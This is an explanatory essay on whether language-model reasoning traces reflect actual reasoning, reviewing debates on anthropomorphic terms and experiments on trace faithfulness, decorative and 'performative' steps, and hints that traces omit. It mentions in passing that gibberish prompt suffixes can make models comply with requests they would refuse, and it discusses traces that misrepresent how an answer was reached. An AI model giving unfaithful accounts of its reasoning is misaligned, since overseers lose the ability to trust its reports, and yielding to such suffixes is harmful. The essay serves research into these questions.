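McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticized researchers who named parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped the programs had. In a passage quoted in Bender and Inie's *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), McDermott writes that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question "until proven innocent", and may mislead many people, starting with the researcher. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" instead, and then seeing whether anyone could be convinced that it implements some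 part of understanding.

These hopeful labels became known as *wishful mnemonics*, and there are many recent ones. For example, Alibaba's Qwen models write their traces between markers labeled "think" (Højer, 2025, *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*). McDermott's advice doesn't imply that such labels are false. The loop might still turn out to implement understanding after it is renamed G0034, but someone has to show that it does.

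### Advice about words

*Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) applied the warning to language models. Saying that a phone thinks it's in the car park is harmless because everyone knows it's a figure of speech. This is easier to forget with language models, which are much better at conversation, so Shanahan recommends that people keep reminding themselves how the models work. Someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of a huge body of text, and "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question.

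Shanahan distinguishes the bare model, which only assigns probabilities to tokens, from the larger systems that companies build around it. The bare model doesn't know that Burundi is south of Rwanda, even if it gives "Burundi" a high probability where that is the correct next word. Knowing which word comes next is different from knowing a fact. For example, we can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle, twinkle, little" doesn't state a fact.

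Shanahan is more open-minded about whole systems, and says that one could in principle warrant talk of beliefs, intentions or reason. For Shanahan, asking whether something "really" has beliefs means asking whether we would still want to use the word once we knew more about it. Some readers took the original paper to be reductionist. Shanahan responded in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that the original paper's strategy was to consider increasingly sophisticated systems, for which talk of belief needs fewer caveats.

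In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) analyzed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that humanlike terms have become more common. They accept that the terms are often useful, but worry that researchers also absorb the assumptions behind them, such as the idea that a model has to reason in natural language.

Bender and Inie object to describing AI systems with verbs such as "think" and "understand" and nouns such as "reasoning" and "chain of thought". They also object to "ignore", because only something that can pay attention can ignore anything. They suggest describing what people use a system to do, and saying what it is "good for" instead of "good at".

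Someone following these warnings might replace "The model worked out that the parcel was not sent on Monday" with "A customer used the model to produce text about a missing parcel, and the text ended with the statement that it was not sent on Monday." The new sentence is accurate on every view of traces, including the view that the model reasons, so it doesn't support the claim that nobody reasoned.

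Bender and Inie also flatly deny that AI makes mistakes or actually answers questions, and they write that its limitations make it fundamentally different from human cognition. These claims are about the systems themselves, so they need evidence beyond the harm that misleading words can do. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, is more careful and offers an "alternative hypothesis" to the claim that models reason. On this hypothesis, the system models the distribution of words and repeatedly outputs likely ones, and the people who test it interpret the result as reasoning.

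### The case against "thinking traces"

Kambhampati and colleagues applied the warning to reasoning traces in their position paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They argue that calling traces "thinking" is wishful, has little evidence behind it, creates false confidence and may lead researchers in the wrong direction.

Kambhampati and colleagues' most vivid example is the word "aha". DeepSeek's researchers reported an "aha moment" in one of their model's traces and considered it one of the model's most impressive behaviors. When a person says "aha", they have usually just realized something. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a model has no such internal state to change, and that after it produces "aha", the next step differs from the previous one only because the text is one token longer.

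This is a fair description of what passes from one step to the next, but it doesn't show that nothing changed. The person at the whiteboard, whose memory resets every ten seconds, also starts each interval with just one more word than before, yet they could have seen the solution right before writing "aha". Similarly, the activations that led to the token might have been very different from those a few steps earlier, and finding out would require looking inside the model. The argument does show that the word alone is poor evidence of a realization. People often write "aha" when they solve problems, so a model trained on their writing may produce it in similar places without having realized anything.

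Kambhampati and colleagues also object to treating the length of a trace as a measure of effort. DeepSeek's model wrote longer traces as training went on, and its developers took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. Other researchers have since trained models to write shorter traces and described that as learning to reason efficiently.

The growth in trace length may have a more mundane explanation. Kambhampati and colleagues point out that the training method divides the reward for the final answer equally among the tokens, which can favor longer traces. If a wrong answer earns a penalty of 0.6, each token's share is 0.006 in a trace of 100 tokens but only 0.0006 in a trace of 1,000. Training then discourages each token of a long failure less than each token of a short one. They also found that a model trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long traces when there was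 no maze to solve.

The proposed neutral name is "derivational trace", which covers intermediate text from people, formal solvers and other systems. It follows McDermott's advice but isn't completely neutral, because a derivation is a series of steps leading to a conclusion.

They also have a positive proposal, which they call speculative. A trace might work as an addition to the prompt that the model has learned to write for itself. For a given task, some additional text may make a correct answer more likely:

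P(Sol(LLM(T + PA), T)) > P(Sol(LLM(T), T))

Here T is the task, PA is the added text, or "prompt augmentation", LLM(x) is the model's output for input x, and Sol(y, T) means that y solves T. Suppose a model answers the parcel question correctly 70% of the time on its own and 95% of the time when 40 specific tokens are added (the figures are invented). Those tokens are a good augmentation regardless of their meaning. Training would teach the model to find suitable tokens for each new task.

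The formula doesn't require the added text to make sense to people. Kambhampati and colleagues note that strings of apparent gibberish, added to a prompt, can make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. But the formula doesn't exclude reasoning either. A customer with a notepad may also be more likely to get the parcel question right after writing down the delivery times, because the customer reasons with the notes. To find out whether a trace works more like the notes or more like the gibberish, we would need to know how it raises the probability of a correct answer.

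The proposal doesn't cover everything a model writes before its answer. If the model looks up the parcel in a delivery company's tracking system, that system has to be able to process the request, so Kambhampati and colleagues treat such requests separately from the trace.

### Do traces make people too trusting?

One practical reason to avoid words like "thinking" is that people may accept a wrong answer if its trace looks like a record of careful thought. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* with five groups of 25 high school graduates. Each participant saw eight mathematics, physics or chemistry problems from a difficult Indian entrance exam for engineering students, along with a model's answers, four correct and four wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgment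 on top of a base payment of $3.

One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw the raw trace from DeepSeek's R1, a summary of it, an explanation arguing that the answer was correct, or an explanation arguing both for and against the answer. The researchers defined *false trust* as the percentage of answers judged correct that were wrong.

| What participants saw | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust | Accuracy of judgments |
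|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Explanation in favor | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Explanation for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces make people accept more answers, whether or not the answers are correct. The position paper goes further and cites the study as showing that people who see a trace are more likely to accept wrong answers than people who see only the answer. The study's figures don't support either claim. People who saw the raw trace accepted many more of the correct answers and almost the same percentage of the wrong ones, so their false trust was lower. Traces also seemed to help people judge answers to problems they said they couldn't solve. Those judgments were right 58.9% of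 the time with a trace and 46.7% without one.

Only the explanation in favor of the answer increased acceptance of wrong answers, by about four percentage points. Each group judged about a hundred wrong answers, so the difference is roughly four judgments. The apparent benefits of traces could also be partly due to chance.

One result fits the original worry. When participants said a trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, but their judgments were right only 55.8% of the time. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of answers and were right 66.7% of the time. However, they rated the trace after judging the answer, so they may have found it helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

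Whether a trace misleads its readers is a separate question from whether anyone reasoned in producing it. A dishonest salesperson, for example, can reason carefully about how to mislead a customer.

### The missing premise

Apart from the remark about "aha", Kambhampati and colleagues hold the cautionary version. They consider it indisputable that traces improve models' performance, and they don't object to research on how traces help the model itself. They accept that a trace can have a meaning people understand, but argue that it doesn't need one, and that a passage that reads like good reasoning may be only an imitation of similar passages in the training data. Users therefore can't rely on what a trace seems to mean when deciding whether to trust an answer.

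Someone could get from this to the no-reasoner view by adding the premise that if anyone had reasoned their way to the answer, the trace would reliably show how, but that isn't true of people. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, whose work Kambhampati and colleagues cite, argued in 1977 that people often can't report accurately on their own mental processes, and this isn't usually taken to show that people don't reason.

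The alternative is to argue that nothing inside the model reasons, whatever the trace looks like. People have tried to show this by pointing to what the model computes, the mistakes it makes and its training.

### "All it does is predict the next token"

Shanahan's first reason for denying that a bare model knows anything is that, at bottom, it only predicts sequences. Taken alone, this is an example of the redescription fallacy, which is treating "it predicts tokens" as a full description of what a model does. One could equally argue that the customer can't be reasoning about the parcel because their neurons are only exchanging chemical signals. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner connect the fallacy to a wider habit of making sweeping claims that no experiment could refute. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, accepts that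 engineers build and train the models by next-token prediction, but denies that this fully describes them.

But Shanahan also argues that a bare model has nothing to check its words against, because it has no access to the world. This is a good reason to doubt that the model has beliefs about where the parcel is. It's less clear that this rules out deduction, since the customer can work out what follows from the two premises without checking anything.

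Højer proposes calling what models do "inference" instead of "reasoning", in the statistical sense of generalizing from a sample. In machine learning, this usually means prediction. So the proposal isn't a form of the subjectless-inference version, on which a conclusion can be drawn from premises even if no one is there to draw it.

In Højer's description, a language model is a *Markov kernel*, a rule that assigns probabilities to the next token based only on the current context. Logical consistency is then a matter of how stable the probabilities are. If someone rewords the parcel premises without changing their logic, the probabilities of what comes next should hardly change. And for a rule of logic such as modus tollens, the model should give the conclusion a high probability:

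κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

Here x stands for the premises, y for the conclusion, and κ(y | x) for the probability that the model continues from x to y. If the model gives "So it was not sent on Monday" a probability of 0.97, then δ is 0.03. For Højer, a value above zero means the "reasoning" is imperfect. Training only teaches the model to reproduce regularities in its data, so nothing guarantees that δ will be zero.

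These measures could be useful for comparing models, but they don't separate things that reason from things that don't. A person who understood the premises perfectly might complain about the delivery company instead of stating the conclusion. People are also sensitive to wording. Højer cites the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's finding that people choose differently when the same problem is worded differently. The Markov description also fits the person at the whiteboard, whose next word depends only on what is already on the board.

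Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) make a similar case about *abduction*, which is inferring an explanation from evidence, in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* If a user asks why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model might mention a weak battery and thick engine oil, then say the battery is more likely. A mechanic who gave this answer would have compared the two explanations. According to Floridi and colleagues, the model only reproduces the way people write about such problems, and it doesn't test the hypotheses it generates unless it is connected to other systems.

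Floridi and colleagues explain why models sometimes do better than people on reasoning tests by comparing the models to a student who has seen many worked examples and matches a new problem to one of them. But a student who does this still draws a conclusion, even if they don't understand the subject very well. The comparison also fits poorly with the case of OpenAI's model, which solved a famous open problem in May 2026. The model may have learned useful methods from its training data, but there was no known solution for it to copy.

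### Mistakes and origins

In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues examine two general strategies for showing that language models don't have minds, and conclude that neither is decisive. Two of the four philosophers work at Google.

The *robustness strategy* is based on mistakes. Suppose a student does well on their own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor would start to suspect that the student had memorized the answers. Likewise, if a model solves a problem but fails when a minor detail changes, we should be less confident that it solved the original by reasoning.

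Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this can be good evidence, but argue that mistakes often have other explanations. For example, models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as individual letters. The mistake reflects a limit in their input more than poor reasoning.

Another example comes from an old riddle. A father dies in a car crash, and his injured son is taken to a hospital, where the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle said the *mother* had died. But people make similar mistakes, and nobody concludes from them that people can't reason. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people often say "two" without noticing that it should be Noah.

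Arguments from mistakes also have to be repeated for each new model. We learn little from one model's failure on the altered riddle about a later model that gets it right, whereas the eliminative version is supposed to apply to both.

The *etiological strategy* is based on how a model came to be, or on the mechanism that produces its outputs. One version is that we don't need to suppose the model reasons, because its training already explains what it does. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this works only if the explanations from training and from reasoning compete, and the one from training is better.

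Explanations in terms of mechanism and explanations in terms of reasoning are often compatible. Explaining a customer's behavior in terms of brain cells doesn't show that the customer wasn't reasoning. Predicting the last word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is …" is a logic exercise, so a model could learn to reason by learning to predict.

The explanation about training isn't obviously better either. "It was trained to predict tokens" applies equally well to a right answer and a wrong one, so it doesn't help us predict which the model will give. The hypothesis that the model can apply modus tollens is more useful because it predicts that the model will also succeed if the question is about a train or a birthday card. A failure would count against the hypothesis.

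The other form of the etiological strategy is to argue that reasoning or understanding requires a history that models don't have, such as conversations in which they had to work out what other speakers meant. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that training on human feedback may teach models something about people's intentions, and that researchers disagree about which kinds of history are necessary.

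The etiological strategy works better in some other cases, such as reports of pain. A model that has read many descriptions of pain can produce one as convincing as a sincere report without feeling anything, so its training may fully explain what it writes. It's harder to explain correct answers to new problems this way, because resembling earlier answers isn't enough to make a new one correct.

Grzankowski and colleagues recommend attributing minds to models by default, at least for undemanding mental states such as beliefs and desires. If a pen pal seemed coherent and rational for years, we would assume they had a mind, and we shouldn't change our view merely because they turned out to be a machine. McDermott starts from the opposite default, that a program doesn't count as understanding anything until someone shows that it does. One reason to side with McDermott is that developers train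 models on human writing, so we should expect the models' outputs to look thoughtful whether or not any thinking takes place.

Even the more generous default doesn't establish that the model reasoned about the parcel. Grzankowski and colleagues list "rational deliberation" with consciousness among the more demanding mental phenomena, and urge greater caution about attributing these. Their view might justify saying that the model worked through the parcel problem if doing so takes only a few simple beliefs and a transition between them, but not yet if it counts as deliberation.

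The opposite mistake to treating models as human is to deny that they have an ability because they don't exercise it as humans do. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe one form of this mistake in a passage that Grzankowski and colleagues quote. When a model does at least as well as the average person but uses a different strategy, people tend to take the difference as proof that the model's solution isn't general. Suppose a model compared thousands of delivery schedules at once before writing "not". No customer would solve the parcel problem that way, but the method might still work on other parcels, and it might still be a way of drawing the conclusion.

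## Do the written steps do any work in reaching the answer?

A trace can contain a sound argument that has no effect on the answer. Suppose that before a model starts writing the parcel trace, its answer is already fixed: the parcel was not sent on Monday. Then nobody could have reached that conclusion through the written steps. To find out whether this happens, researchers alter the steps, remove them or stop the model early, and check whether the answer changes.

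*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes from a question to an answer. The question can shape the trace, which then shapes the answer, or it can shape the answer directly, bypassing the trace. Both routes can operate at once, as when a customer half remembers a delivery date and also checks their notes.

A model might do better with a trace simply because it gets to compute for longer, whatever is written in it. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, points out that a longer trace usually changes the words, the activations inside the model and the amount of computation all at once.

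### What extra tokens make possible

Few people dispute that traces improve results. *LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) tested three models with four to eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each model answered some questions after writing out steps and others directly. The questions included arithmetic word problems from GSM8K and SVAMP, and yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA that require combining several facts.

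| Model | GSM8K, with steps / without | SVAMP, with steps / without | StrategyQA, with steps / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90% / 17% | 97% / 68% | 87% / 40% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90% / 33% | 93% / 70% | 87% / 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% / 8% | 70% / 49% | 77% / 72% |

Guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right, so Qwen3-8B's 40% may partly reflect answers that the scoring program couldn't read. The differences in arithmetic are too large to explain this way.

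One reason for a language model to write out steps is that it has a fixed number of layers, which are stages of computation that run one after another. Suppose five parcels are in five lockers, and a list describes 500 swaps between the lockers. The natural way to find where each parcel ends up is to work through the swaps in order, updating the arrangement after each one. A model with 48 layers has only 48 stages to do this if it must answer immediately. If it writes down the new arrangement after each swap, every token it writes gives it another 48 stages, which can start from the latest arrangement.

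William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a general result of this kind in 2023. Their idealized model has a fixed number of layers, a simplified form of attention (the operation by which a model draws on earlier tokens) and limited numerical precision. If it has to answer at once, it can solve only problems that very shallow circuits can solve. If it can first write tokens in proportion to the input's length, it can also solve problems like the one about the lockers. If the number of tokens can grow polynomially, meaning as any fixed power of the input's length, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

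This enlarges the class of solvable problems only if, as most theorists believe, shallow circuits can't already solve all of them. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them or that real models use their traces this way. But it does explain how written steps could be essential to reaching an answer. In the proof, the tokens record the successive states of a calculation, so changing them would change the result.

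Other experiments show that tokens can help without recording anything. Wang reviews work in which researchers replaced the written steps with meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, and models kept much of the benefit of a trace on some tasks.

Filler dots can't record intermediate results as a list of locker arrangements does, because they are the same whatever the question. But the model computes activations at each dot, and it can use these when it produces the answer. The dots therefore let it do more calculations in parallel, though not a longer chain of calculations in which each depends on the last.

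If a model answered the parcel question correctly after a row of dots, any inference would have taken place in the activations, not in the dots. Wang thinks the activations are generally the best place to look for reasoning, but allows for exceptions, such as systems that force the answer to depend on the written steps.

### Traces from the wrong maze

The most striking evidence that a trace's content may not matter comes from Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained small models to find paths through mazes because a program can check every line of the resulting traces.

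The traces came from A*, a standard search method that explores promising cells first. It gives each cell n a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of steps from the start, and h(n) is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. A cell four steps from the start, with the goal three columns and four rows away, gets a score of 4 + 7 = 11. A* always continues from the cell with the lowest score, and its trace lists each cell it adds to its list of cells to explore or finishes exploring.

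Each model had about 380 million parameters and learned only from mazes, 500,000 of them. One model learned from mazes paired only with correct paths. Another learned to write the A* search trace before the path. For a third, the researchers shuffled the traces, so each maze came with the trace from a different maze, followed by the correct path for the maze given.

On new mazes of the kind used in training, the model that had learned without traces found a correct path 10.0% of the time. With correct traces, the figure was 79.9%. With swapped traces, it was 83.3%. The researchers repeated the comparison between correct and swapped traces on other kinds of maze:

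| Mazes used in training | Mazes used in the test | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors without loops | Same kind | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Corridors without loops | Corridors with fewer branches | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Corridors without loops | Open caves | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Same kind | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Open caves | 62.1% | 95.4% |

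After training on swapped traces, a model would write a search of one maze and then a correct path through another. The search in the trace can't have produced that path, so the model must have found it some other way, presumably in its activations. The trace is a very clear example of text that has the form of problem-solving but plays no part in solving the problem.

By contrast, when the first model trained on correct traces found a correct path on familiar mazes, its trace was also valid 97.7% of the time. The link between correct paths and valid traces was weaker on harder problems. In a separate test, a model trained on 50,000 mazes solved only 16.2% of the problems that needed the longest searches, and just over half of those solutions had valid traces. But the standard of validity is strict. A person who made one slip in a thousand lines of working would also fail it, because a single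 wrong line makes a whole trace invalid, even if the line has no bearing on the path.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained their models further by rewarding correct answers, as in R1-Zero's training, but this didn't fix the traces. For the model trained on mazes with randomly placed walls and correct traces, accuracy on corridor mazes rose from 40.8% to 63.7%, while the share of its correct solutions with valid traces fell from 89.0% to 52.1%.

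Valmeekam and colleagues also mixed correct and swapped traces in a smaller training set. Accuracy fell to between 60% and 65% when a quarter, half or three quarters of the traces were swapped, and rose again when all of them were. They conclude that consistency matters more than meaning.

This result could also mean that the model relied on its traces to some extent, and that the mixture made them unreliable. If a model trained on correct traces ignored their content, swapping a quarter of them should have done little harm, but accuracy fell. When every trace is swapped, a model can learn to disregard them all. Alternatively, mixed traces may just be harder to learn.

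One of these models wrote extremely long traces on open grids, where there was no maze to solve, which adds to Valmeekam and colleagues' doubts about whether their models had learned to search. After training on corridor mazes, the model solved only five of 100 open grids and often reached the 32,000-token limit, whereas A* would have gone almost straight to the goal. Because the model had never encountered an open grid, this shows that its skill generalized poorly, but not that it made no use of its traces on familiar mazes.

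### Do the maze results carry over to larger models?

Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a model already trained on a large body of text, and this time wrote the traces in English.

| Test mazes | Trained on solutions only | Trained on correct traces | Trained on swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Corridors with fewer branches | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
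| Open caves | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |

The researchers describe these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, because swapped traces raised accuracy far above the 1.3% the model scored on the first kind of maze before this training. But training on solutions alone did too, and swapped traces gave no advantage over it in any of these tests and did clearly worse in the caves. Correct traces helped a great deal in one test and hurt in another. The surprising part of the original finding, that an irrelevant trace is much better than none, therefore didn't carry over. The researchers note that Qwen may already have been trained on mazes, which would explain how well it did without traces.

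Studies of other tasks are more favorable to their view. Kambhampati and colleagues summarize experiments in which they trained Llama and Qwen models to answer questions, using correct answers with either correct or incorrect traces. The models trained on incorrect traces did better than those trained on correct ones. Another group found that a small model still improved at mathematics and coding when it learned from traces full of wrong calculations. However, they compared it with the same model before training, so, as with Qwen3-8B, the result doesn't show how much the traces themselves contributed.

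All of these experiments change a model's training data. They show that a model *can* learn to give right answers after useless text, but not that other models' traces are useless. If every wrong trace in the data is followed by a right answer, the model is trained to ignore the trace. A reasoning model rewarded for correct answers learns instead from traces it writes itself. If a certain way of writing makes correct answers more likely, training will reinforce it.

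Results about failures also become outdated quickly. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers at Apple reported a "complete accuracy collapse" in reasoning models under simple conditions, and such models then won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Tests of what a trace contributes usually require the raw trace and often the model's activations. Several leading companies publish neither, so these tests are harder to repeat on the newest models, and the best evidence about large models comes from those that anyone can download.

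### Altering and removing steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, examined such models one step at a time. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, stopped the model there and asked for its answer. They then measured how much the change had affected the probability of the model's original answer. They did this once with all the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, and averaged the two effects:

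TTS(s) = ½ (|effect of s with earlier steps intact| + |effect of s with earlier steps altered|)

TTS stands for "True-Thinking Score". In an invented example, altering a step lowers the probability of the original answer from 0.960 to 0.958 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.400 to 0.394 when they aren't. The effects are 0.002 and 0.006, so the score is their average, 0.004. Zhao and colleagues treat steps that score 0.005 or less as "decorative".

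On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative by this standard. The figure was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, a model with roughly a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Decorative and effective steps often alternated within a single trace. Models kept most of their accuracy when the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but accuracy fell quickly when the highest-scoring steps were deleted instead.

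"Decorative" may be too strong a word for some of these steps. If a customer checks a sum and finds it correct, the check doesn't change the answer, but it is still reasoning. A model might also detect an altered number and correct it, and the step would then get a low score *because* the model had processed it carefully.

The second half of the test partly answers this objection. In one example, the researchers altered the earlier numbers but left a correct check in place. The model could have used the check to recover the right answer, but it ignored the check and gave a wrong one. In another example, the check led the model to the right answer. Zhao and colleagues could also push a model toward using or disregarding a step by adding a particular pattern to its activations. The same sentence can therefore affect the answer or not, depending on what happens inside the model.

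Swaroop and colleagues made a cruder change, replacing a step with an irrelevant fact. They then let the model continue from there and measured how much less likely its original answer had become. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, the replacement made the answer about 1.8 times less likely on average, while cutting off the trace from that step onward made it about 32 times less likely. On StrategyQA, the replacement made the answer only about 1.1 times less likely, and the cut about 1.2 times.

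So the steps mattered much more for arithmetic than for general knowledge questions. The researchers also strengthened the connection by training the model on traces in which an altered step had changed the outcome. After this training, the model's original answers on GSM8K became about 3.8 times less likely when a step was replaced, and its accuracy hardly changed. Training therefore partly determines how much an answer depends on the written steps.

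Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, kept only problems that a model solved with a trace but failed in at least four of five attempts without one, so that the trace was clearly needed. They then removed as many steps as they could while the model still got the right answer at least four times out of five.

Across five models, the steps that remained made up between 18% and 31% of the part of the trace needed to reach the answer. The models needed the trace as a whole, but most of its sentences could be removed. Many human proofs are similar, since a reader who has the main lemmas can fill in the rest.

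It was hard to tell from the text which steps were important. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the trace, classified at most 60% of steps correctly. A small classifier using activations from the model that wrote the trace got at least 80% right, even though those activations were taken before the later steps were written. This supports the cautionary version of the no-reasoner view, because it shows that a passage can look important when it isn't.

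### When the answer comes before the argument

If a model's answer is fixed early in the trace, the later steps can't be how it reached that answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for such cases in DeepSeek's R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion).

The researchers compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its trace. The first used a *probe*, a small classifier applied to the model's activations. In the second, they interrupted the model and made it answer. In the third, another language model read the text so far and judged which answer, if any, the trace had reached. If the first two methods succeed much earlier than the third, the model has an answer that its trace doesn't yet reveal.

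This was common on MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall. One question was about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe predicted R1's answer with over 90% confidence from the start, but the trace opened with a statement about needing to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such text "performative".

The pattern changed on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers measured the difference between how quickly the probe and the reader of the trace improved as the trace went on, so a value near zero means they improved at about the same rate. For R1, the average difference was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it fell less, from 0.435 to 0.227. Smaller versions of R1 also reached their answers later than the full model on the same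 questions.

An early answer is expected when a question tests recall. Someone who knows a capital city doesn't have to work it out, and if a teacher insists on an explanation, they may write one that played no part in their answer. Harder questions are better evidence about reasoning, and on those the answer mostly formed as the model wrote the text.

The study also bears on Kambhampati and colleagues' argument that an "aha" in a trace can't mark a realization because models have no internal state to change. One question was about the output of a line of code in Python 3. R1 first favored the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in it reached 90%. Then the trace turned to a difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. So something inside the model did change at about the same time as the answer in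 the text.

That is one example, and the overall pattern is weaker. According to the paper's abstract, backtracking and "aha" moments occur "almost exclusively" when the probe's prediction shifts sharply. But in the detailed results for R1 on the easier questions, they made up 4.5% of the steps in ordinary traces and 2.0% in traces where the probe was confident throughout, so they were rarer, but not absent, when the probe was confident. They also didn't reliably come just before or just after a shift.

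Other researchers have looked for the point at which traces stop mattering. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often move from temporary guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before the trace ends. Stopping the model there shortened traces by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) places the point much later, 70% to 100% of the way through the trace, depending on the task. On GSM8K, the point came at the fifth of six steps.

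Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that later steps tended to have *more* effect. The methods may explain the disagreement. If someone alters a number just before the model has to answer, the model may copy it, even if the right answer was settled long before. On any of these accounts, though, much of the text comes before the answer settles, and finding that the last part has no effect isn't evidence that the earlier part has none.

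### Sentences that steer the rest

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025, *Thought Anchors*) had a model rewrite its own traces many times to find out what that earlier text does. They used a 14-billion-parameter version of R1 and examined one correct and one incorrect trace for each of ten difficult mathematics problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences.

For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it, so that it would write something else in its place, and 100 times from just after it. They then compared the final answers, counting only the cases in which the replacement had a clearly different meaning:

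importance = D<sub>KL</sub>[p(answer without the sentence) ‖ p(answer with the sentence)]

D<sub>KL</sub> is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero when they are the same.

One of their problems asks how many digits the number 66666, written in base 16, has in base 2. Each of the five base-16 digits corresponds to four binary digits, so the model's trace was first leading to 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 40% of continuations reach 19 without a certain sentence, 90% reach it with that sentence, and the rest give 20. The importance of the sentence is then 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75.

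Sentences that made a plan, expressed doubt or went back to an earlier step mattered most. Calculations mattered less, even though they had the largest effect when the researchers interrupted the model before and after each sentence and made it answer. The results differ because a plan determines where the trace goes, even if it doesn't yet contain the answer. A calculation may bring the model to its answer, but the model will probably do that calculation anyway once it has written the plan.

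The researchers found some support for this inside the model. Some parts of its attention mechanism concentrated on a few earlier sentences, which were often plans, doubts or checks. The researchers also blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later ones. The results correlated positively with those of the rewriting experiment in 19 of the 20 traces, but the average correlation was only 0.20.

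This is some of the best evidence that the content of a trace matters. All the continuations could add about the same number of tokens, so extra computation alone can't explain why one sentence led to different answers from another. But the study was small, and Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. A single sentence is most likely to change the answer when the model could easily get the problem right or wrong, so the results may not apply to easy problems.

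### Hints that the trace leaves out

A trace can contribute to an answer and still be misleading about how the model reached it. In a common test of faithfulness, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." If the model switches its answer to B, they check whether its trace mentions the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated this test with three small models. At least 80% of the traces before a switched answer did not mention the hint. In one test with two larger models, of 32 and 70 billion parameters, the figure fell to 65%. These figures may be too high, because the model used to detect mentions of the hint found only 31% of those the researchers identified by hand.

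*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires a faithful explanation to describe the computation correctly and disclose every cause critical to the answer. By this demanding standard, leaving out the professor makes the trace unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava reply that an explanation can be incomplete without being false, and that omitting a hint doesn't show that the written steps did nothing to produce the answer.

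They tested the second point by separating two effects of the hint. The direct effect is how much the probability of the hinted answer changes when they add the hint to the question but keep the original trace:

direct effect = p(question with hint, original trace) − p(question, original trace)

The indirect effect is how much it changes when they leave the hint out of the question but use the trace that the model wrote under its influence:

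indirect effect = p(question, trace written with hint) − p(question, original trace)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the probability of B is 0.10 with the original question and trace. Adding the hint to the question raises it to 0.35, a direct effect of 0.25. Using the other trace instead, with no hint in the question, raises it to 0.40, an indirect effect of 0.30.

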